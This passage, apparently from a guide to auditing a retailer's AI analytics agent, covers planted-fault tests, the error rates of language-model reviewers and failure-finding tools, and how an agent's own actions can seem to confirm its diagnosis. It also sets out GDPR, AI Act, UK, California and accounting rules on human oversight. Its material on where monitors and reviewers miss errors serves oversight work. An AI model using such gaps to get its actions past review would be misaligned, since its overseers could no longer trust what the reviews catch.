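| A duplicated table: the morning's orders load twice | 1,200 orders instead of 600, and a conversion rate of 6.0% | Compare the total with the payment provider's and stop |
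| A false spike: 5,000 invented visits from a healthy campaign | A rate of 2.4% and a campaign whose visitors rarely buy | Notice that the advertising platform charged for no extra clicks |

The third fault looks almost exactly like the morning of 3 November, and an agent that pauses the campaign has reached a plausible conclusion from false data.

The auditor should include ordinary mornings with no planted fault, since otherwise an agent that suspects a fault every day would get a perfect score. She should also send the results through the usual monitoring and reports without telling anyone which cases are planted. Suppose there are 20 planted faults. The agent halts on 11 of them, the software checks catch 4 more, the manager spots 2 in her Friday report, and 3 lead to a wrong action. The retailer then knows which safeguards caught the faults, but with only 20 cases, the overall catch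 rate of 85% could be anywhere from 62% to 97%.

A colleague can test the auditor in the same way, by planting errors for her to find. If she finds only 14 of 20, or 70%, her 300 clean checks rule out only error rates above about 1.4%, rather than 1%.

The retailer can also replay real faults from its past, like the logging fault that made usage of OpenAI's connectors appear to fall. It has to remove the later messages that explain the fault, or the agent will look up the answer. Microsoft tells customers of its operations agents to audit them regularly and simulate edge cases. Microsoft's initial evaluation did not cover goals that change while the agent is running, or several agents working together, so customers who do either have particular reason to follow that advice.

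### Language models as reviewers

If each check takes half an hour, 300 checks take 150 hours. A second language model can read the agent's queries in minutes, but somebody has to measure how often that model is wrong.

*Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (Liu, Wu and Fang, 2026) did this for a model that was already reviewing queries about telecom customers. Analysts had noticed that the model kept rejecting good queries for reasons that made no sense. Two of the researchers checked 234 queries, mostly ones the model had flagged, and then a random sample of 200. The last two columns below give Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when the model and the humans agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 when they always agree.

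| Reviewer | Rejected correct queries, telecom data | The same, public financial data | Agreement, hard set | Agreement, random set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (in use) | 77.1% | 5.7% | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 4.7% | 17.0% | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 3.7% | 7.5% | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.6% | 7.5% | 0.71 | 0.93 |

The 77.1% comes from a set chosen to contain the reviewer's likely mistakes, so it isn't the normal rate. About two-thirds of the reviewer's false rejections occurred because the model treated only codes A to D as valid in a column where E and z were also legitimate, and faulted queries that included those two. When Liu and colleagues changed the prompt to prevent this, the model instead passed more than half of the faulty queries. GPT-5.4 mini rejected few correct queries but passed 35.7% of the faulty ones.

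COSO suggests cross-checking outputs across independent models. Liu and colleagues found that this helps only if every reviewing model is good. Adding GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.4 mini gave worse results than using GPT-5.4 mini alone. With the three stronger models, the company accepts a verdict when all three agree and sends the rest, about 10%, to a person. Agreement with humans on the accepted verdicts is 0.79, so all three models still make some of the same errors.

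A reviewer that can query the data seems to do well. The reviewing agent that Jin and colleagues built ran up to 30 rounds of test queries on each benchmark example, and experts upheld 83% of its flags on BIRD and 89% on Spider 2.0-Snow. But more than half of those examples were faulty, and a flag is much more likely to be right when errors are that common. If only 1% of the retailer's 10,000 actions are wrong, a reviewer that catches 86% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct actions will produce 86 true flags and 495 false ones. *Automated Discovery of Test Oracles for Database Management Systems Using LLMs* (2025) reports this problem in the search for bugs in database software, where real bugs are so rare that even an accurate model's false reports far outnumber them.

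Reviewing a whole investigation is harder than reviewing one query. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models of early 2026 to find the first mistake in failed runs. On long software-engineering runs, the best model found the exact step 26.8% of the time. On bioinformatics data analysis, the task closest to an analytics agent's work, runs averaged ten steps and GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63.2% of the time, though on only 38 failed runs. Deciding whether a run had failed at all was easier, but models tended either to flag good runs or to miss failures. In software engineering, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 missed about two-thirds of the failures.

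Training a model specifically to find faulty steps helps, within limits. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports scores of only 16% and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, both from 2025, when they looked for faulty steps without help. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes a trained model that finds the exact step 82% of the time on new kinds of task. When the runs came from agent software that it hadn't seen in training, its accuracy fell to 49%, no better than always guessing the last step. A retailer that buys such a tool should first test it on its own agent's records, including some with planted faults.

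For now, model reviewers are best used to choose extra cases for a person to examine. The human auditor should still review the random sample, which should include actions the model passed, because any problems it missed will be among those actions.

### When the agent's actions seem to confirm its diagnosis

After the agent paused the campaign on 3 November, the conversion rate went back up to 3.0%, as it would have whether or not pausing was the right decision. The pause removed 5,000 visits that had produced almost no orders that morning, and the rate would have risen just as much if half of those visitors had been planning to buy on Friday. The pause also stopped new data about the campaign from coming in. If the agent then saves the note "pausing new campaigns restores conversion", it will be quicker to pause the next one.

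Discounts have a similar problem, because many dips end on their own. Suppose the agent takes 5% off every order on the day after a bad day, and does this 20 times over six months. Conversion averages 2.5% on the bad days and 3.0% on the discount days, so the agent attributes the half-point increase to the discount.

A holdout group, a random tenth of visitors who were not offered the discount, converted at 2.9% over the same 20 days. Most of the recovery therefore happened without the discount.

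The difference determines whether the policy makes money. An average order is worth £50 and earns the retailer £25 at full price, or £22.50 with the discount. The other nine-tenths of visitors made 360,000 visits and placed 10,800 orders, which earned £243,000.

| Compared with | Conversion without the discount | Earnings without it | Effect of the discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bad days before | 2.5% | £225,000 | £18,000 gained |
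| The untouched group | 2.9% | £261,000 | £18,000 lost |

The untouched group made only 40,000 visits, so its rate is uncertain. The discount's true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 0.07 points to a rise of 0.27. It needed to add 0.3 points to pay for itself, so it would lose money even at the top of that range.

The agent must not choose which customers go into the untouched group, and each customer should stay in it from one visit to the next. The tool could also refuse a random one in ten of the agent's requests to pause a campaign, and let those campaigns run for a week under a spending cap. The retailer would pay for some bad advertising but learn what happens when campaigns the agent tried to pause keep running. The untouched group's figures also make a better baseline for the agent's forecasts, which would otherwise treat the results of its past discounts as normal trading.

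### Who should do it

The data team should run the nightly test questions and the monitoring, because it knows the tables and can fix faults quickly. But it shouldn't audit definitions it wrote.

In a large company, internal audit is the natural choice to audit the agent. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's main international body, describes internal audit as an independent third line in its *Statements of Position*, updated in July 2026. The first two lines are the managers who run a process and the specialists who oversee its risks. If the head of audit also takes on second-line duties, the IIA asks for safeguards. For example, an internal auditor who helped design the agent's spending limits should let someone else audit them.

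The IIA notes that not every organisation has to have an internal audit function. A small retailer could ask an analyst from another department to check six decisions a week and pay an outside firm to repeat some of the checks once a year. The advertising agency would also find an outside firm more convincing, since it has no reason to trust the retailer's own staff. However, the firm knows less about the business. The retailer also pays the firm's fee, so it should let the firm draw the sample itself.

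Professional bodies are updating their guidance to cover AI. COSO tells companies to treat AI outputs as claims that need validation, and to design controls that stop small errors from spreading. It lists agents that carry out tasks with little human input as a separate type of system with its own controls. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, has added AI auditing and continuous assurance to its audit framework and updated its guideline on samples. In August 2026, IIA Belgium's *IIA AI Knowledge Center* (2026) announced new tools for applying the IIA's framework for auditing AI. Many audit departments have probably not yet examined an agent. In June, the IIA's *Agentic AI* (2026), a webinar for its members, still said agents might not be on their audit plan for the year.

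## When the law requires a record, an explanation or a human

No law on AI requires the retailer to audit or even record its agent's decisions to pause advertisements. A pause affects the retailer's own sales and an agency it has a contract with, and most internal analytics has similarly limited effects. Legal duties usually depend on what an action does and to whom, so two actions by the same agent can fall under very different rules. The retailer sells in Britain and France, so it has to consider both UK and EU law.

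| Action | Who it affects | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reorder 200 coats | The retailer and its supplier | Contract and accounting law |
| Raise one customer's price | The customer | Data-protection and consumer law |
| Refuse a customer credit | The customer | Limits on automated decisions; in the EU, high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Cut a worker's shifts | The worker | Employment law, and often the same rules as for credit |
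| Post a stock write-down to the accounts | Investors, lenders and the tax authority | Accounting law and, for listed companies, rules on internal controls |

One duty in the EU's AI Act applies even to the first row. Companies that use AI must take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, softened this duty. Companies do not have to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level of understanding.

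### Decisions that software makes about a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects on them or affect them "similarly significantly". The regulation's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

A worker whose hours drop from 32 to 24 a week loses a quarter of her pay, which is very likely a significant effect. A customer who pays £100 for a coat that others bought for £90 probably isn't significantly affected. Under guidance that European data-protection authorities adopted in 2018, the effect of a personalised price could be significant if the price is so high that it effectively prevents someone from buying. Separately, since May 2022 EU consumer law has required online sellers to tell customers when automated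 decision-making has personalised a price.

A company may still automate a significant decision about a person if that is necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let her reach a human, give her view and contest the outcome.

Suppose the retailer lets customers pay 30 days after delivery. Its agent assesses each application and recommends accepting or refusing it, and a clerk clicks "confirm". The retailer could say that the clerk decides, so the decision is not "solely" automated and the rule does not apply.

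### When a person only confirms the recommendation

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a similar argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked how it had scored her, the agency described its method only broadly and called the details a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

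The German court that referred the case saw a gap if only the lender counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The lawyer Ruth Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that Article 22 therefore binds the agency, not just the lender.

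If the retailer's agent scores customers and passes the scores to an outside lender that nearly always follows them, the retailer may be making an automated credit decision even though it lends no money.

The retailer's own clerk is a little different, because the same company produces the score and makes the decision. But the reasoning supports the same conclusion. Under the 2018 guidance, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers the relevant data. If the clerk confirms everything in a few seconds, Article 22 probably still applies. Her click counts as review in the sense defined at the start, but it may have no legal effect.

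The judgment sets no percentage for how often someone must follow a score before the score counts as the decision, and the agreement rate is a poor measure anyway. Suppose the agent recommends 1,000 refusals, and a later check finds that 30 were mistakes. A clerk who overturned 25 of the mistakes and confirmed everything else agreed with the agent 97.5% of the time. A clerk who overturned only one mistake agreed 99.9% of the time. Both clerks look like rubber stamps, although the first caught most of the mistakes.

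The retailer therefore needs evidence of what the clerk did. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that an organisational chart is no evidence of meeting the AI Act's oversight duty. It calls for a named reviewer with authority to decide, the conditions under which she steps in, a route for escalating problems, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. The same evidence would help under Article 22.

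### What a legal explanation has to contain

A person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what that means in a case where an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The case suggests that companies shouldn't assume small contracts are exempt.

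According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses someone's credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell them how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't use it to understand or challenge the decision.

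For a refused application at the retailer, an adequate answer might look like this:

```
data we used:    your payments to us over the past 12 months
how we used it:  we refuse 30-day credit to anyone who has paid us
                 more than 30 days late twice or more in that time
your result:     two late payments, in March and August
what would have
changed it:      one late payment instead of two
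to challenge it: reply to this message, and a named member of staff
                 will look at your case again
```

The retailer can write this only if it applies that rule. If a language model weighs the application freely and then writes a reason, that reason may not describe the procedure actually applied. A fixed rule therefore suits credit decisions well, with the model limited to tasks such as finding missing documents.

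The retailer can't refuse to answer just because its vendor treats the agent's prompt as a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The retailer's contract with the vendor should allow this disclosure.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending it as part of a wider revision of EU digital law. An early compromise text among member states appeared to drop the amendment, according to the digital-rights group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the member states agreed their position on the data-protection changes on 21 October. The existing rules stay in force until the EU institutions agree on a final text, as the law firm NautaDutilh explains in *The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

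### The AI Act: which duties, and from when

The AI Act has its own set of duties for "high-risk" systems. Most of them were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the July amendment postponed them:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and employment |
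| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices |

The European Commission's *Employment* guidance gives the example of a retailer whose software assigns shifts using punctuality, no-shows and managers' ratings. The system is high-risk because workers with lower rankings may get fewer shifts and less pay. Software that tracks parcels and alerts an employee when one goes off its route is not high-risk, because it doesn't evaluate the employee. An agent that forecasts a quiet Tuesday and recommends ten staff instead of twelve is closer to the parcel tracker if a manager chooses who stays at home, but closer to the shift scheduler if it picks the two workers from their sales records.

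The European Commission's *Essential Services* examples make a similar distinction for credit. Software that scores a person for consumer credit is high-risk, but software that sorts customers for personalised offers is not, as long as its classification plays no part in judging whether they can repay. Suppose the retailer's agent labels some customers "low value" to decide who gets a discount, and a year later an engineer adds that label to the credit check. The retailer may have accidentally made the labelling system high-risk without changing how it works.

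The law firm Arthur Cox reports in *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems* that, under the Commission's draft guidance, human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems and does not take them out of that category. Article 22, by contrast, does not apply to a decision that the retailer's clerk really makes. The guidance also treats a complex system of several agents as a whole, so splitting the scoring and the refusal between two agents is unlikely to take the system out of the high-risk category. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act with final authority.

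#### Logs and oversight

The vendor must build a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout the system's life. The European Commission's *Article 12* page lists the purposes of these logs, such as spotting risks and monitoring how the system operates, but specifies exact contents only for remote biometric identification. A log could meet this duty without containing the metric's definition, the data snapshot or the query text. The decision record described earlier contains much more.

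The vendor must also make oversight possible. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The retailer, as the "deployer" that uses the system, has duties of its own. The European Commission's *Article 26* page requires it to:

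- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative
- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law says otherwise
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them
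- suspend the system and notify the vendor and the authorities if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights

A manager with 18 seconds for each approval may have the authority but not the support. The six-month rule also has a gap, because it covers only logs the retailer controls. If the vendor holds the logs and deletes them after 30 days, the retailer may have broken no rule and still have nothing to show a worker who disputes a cut in her hours.

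Six months is a minimum, but the GDPR allows a company to keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purpose of the data requires. The retailer therefore needs a stated reason for each retention period, such as the deadline for bringing an employment claim, and can't keep every worker's record for ten years in case it proves useful.

#### An explanation even when a human decided

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it matters most where a human reviewer's involvement means that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't apply. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

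It is unclear when this right begins. The July amendment postponed the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, which appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. A worker could therefore argue that she already has the right. The retailer could answer that no system is legally high-risk until the definition applies in December 2027. The retailer's reading seems stronger, but explaining decisions now takes little effort, and the GDPR already requires an explanation for solely automated decisions.

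For a system already on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply to the vendor and private users only if the design changes significantly after that date. This exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. An analytics agent may not stay exempt for long, because vendors often replace the underlying language model, and a new model may well count as a significant change.

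### How Britain and California differ

The UK GDPR used to have the same Article 22 as the EU GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A company may now automate significant decisions on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

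Suppose the retailer's agent automatically refuses credit to a customer in Lyon and another in Leeds. The retailer needs the Lyon customer's explicit consent, a law that authorises the decision, or a good argument that automating it was necessary for the contract. That argument is hard to make if a clerk could have made the decision. For the Leeds customer, the retailer can usually rely on its legitimate interests, provided the safeguards work.

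Under the UK rules, a decision is solely automated if no human has meaningful involvement in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. A decision that a clerk approves without real review is therefore likely to count as solely automated in the UK too. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind UK courts, but they may take it into account.

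California gives a more detailed test. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision-making took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. For a human to count as involved, that person must:

1. know how to interpret and use the system's output
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
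3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

The clerk who clicks "confirm" may meet the first and third conditions but fails the second. The retailer could build all three conditions into her screen by showing the payment history alongside the recommendation and recording whether she opened it.

The Californian rules cover lending, housing, education, healthcare and employment, including the assignment of work to employees, but not ordinary advertising. A business must give notice before using the system, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. For example, it need not offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The rules bind only businesses above certain sizes that deal with California residents, so they would affect the retailer only if it had a substantial American operation.

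### Figures that enter the accounts or a bank's risk reports

Strict rules can apply to an action even when it affects no individual customer or worker, because outsiders rely on the resulting figure. Suppose the retailer has 1,000 unsold winter coats in March that cost £70 each. The agent estimates that they will now sell for £40 each and posts a £30,000 write-down, which lowers the year's profit by the same amount.

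The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires accounting records sufficient to show and explain a company's transactions. A private company must keep them for three years and a public company for six. The entry "stock write-down, £30,000" shows the transaction without explaining it, so if only the agent worked out the £40, the retailer should keep the agent's calculation for the same period.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 also requires management at companies listed in the United States to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting work, and at larger companies the outside auditor gives an opinion. The controls should give reasonable assurance that the company records transactions accurately and makes them only with management's authorisation. In Britain, the Corporate Governance Code asks boards of listed companies to declare whether their material controls are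 effective, for financial years that began on or after 1 January 2026. A board may depart from the Code if it explains why.

None of these rules requires a person to approve every entry. Companies have long let software post depreciation each month under a standing authorisation. The American auditing standard AS 2201 lets auditors carry over earlier tests of a fully automated control if the program hasn't changed and the company controls changes to it properly. Carrying over tests makes much less sense for a language model than for a program that always applies the same formula, because the model may estimate £40 today and £48 tomorrow from the same data, a difference of £8,000 in profit.

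The retailer can separate the two parts. The agent proposes a selling price and attaches its evidence. An accountant approves the price, and fixed software calculates and posts the entry. The agent should not have permission to approve its own proposal or change the threshold above which it needs approval.

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets further rules for models in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold. The authority expects these banks to list their models, rank them by risk, make a senior manager responsible for the framework for managing them, and have people independent of the developers validate the models.

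Adding up overdue loans under a fixed definition isn't a model in the usual sense, but an agent that estimates how many borrowers will default probably is, because it uses assumptions to turn data into an estimate. The rules may still apply if a bank calls the agent a calculation, because under the statement banks should also consider applying them to important or complex rule-based methods. A bank would find it easier to validate one compiled metric than an agent that writes a new query each time.

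The AI Act may impose no further requirements here. In the Commission's examples, a system is not high-risk if it only monitors a bank's credit exposure internally, after the bank has made the loans. The bank's supervisor may still care more about the exposure figure than about any other figure the agent produces.

### Who answers for a wrong action

The company that uses the agent is usually held responsible first. Under the GDPR, the company that decides why and how to use personal data must comply and be able to demonstrate it. Blaming the software is unlikely to work in other areas of law either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for wrong information its website's chatbot gave a passenger about a discount, although the airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small claim of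 less than C$1,000 and doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is conventional.

Suppose the agent pauses the joint campaign with the coat manufacturer and triggers the £10,000 penalty. The retailer owes the money even if no employee knew about the pause, because it gave the agent the power to act on its account.

The marketing manager who wrote the rule normally answers to her employer, not to the manufacturer. The retailer might discipline her if she ignored a warning, but she rarely has to pay for an outsider's loss herself. Senior people face more personal risk. The chief executive and finance chief of a company listed in the United States must personally certify its financial reports. British regulators can hold senior bank managers to account for failures in their areas, and neither group can delegate its responsibility to an agent.

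Whether the retailer can recover its £10,000 from the vendor depends mostly on their contract. If the contract limits the vendor's liability to a year's fees of £6,000, the retailer bears at least £4,000 of the loss, and all of it if the agent did what its instructions allowed. The retailer can't use the EU's new Product Liability Directive to claim for lost sales or a contractual penalty. The directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it compensates individuals for injury and for damage to private property or data.

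Vendors also try to limit how customers use their agents. Microsoft advises against using operations agents where they could affect someone's access to credit or employment, or the terms of either, and tells customers to assess their own legal obligations. Such warnings also help vendors avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, under the draft guidance on the Act, companies that sell agent platforms need to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their documentation, marketing and contracts, or take on those duties themselves.

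If the retailer ignores the warning and uses a general-purpose agent to cut shifts, those duties can pass to it. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes in *European Commission's draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* that a deployer who modifies or rebrands a high-risk system may legally become its provider. The same article of the Act covers a company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose. From December 2027, the retailer could have to produce the technical documentation and carry out the conformity assessment for software whose model it has never been able to inspect.
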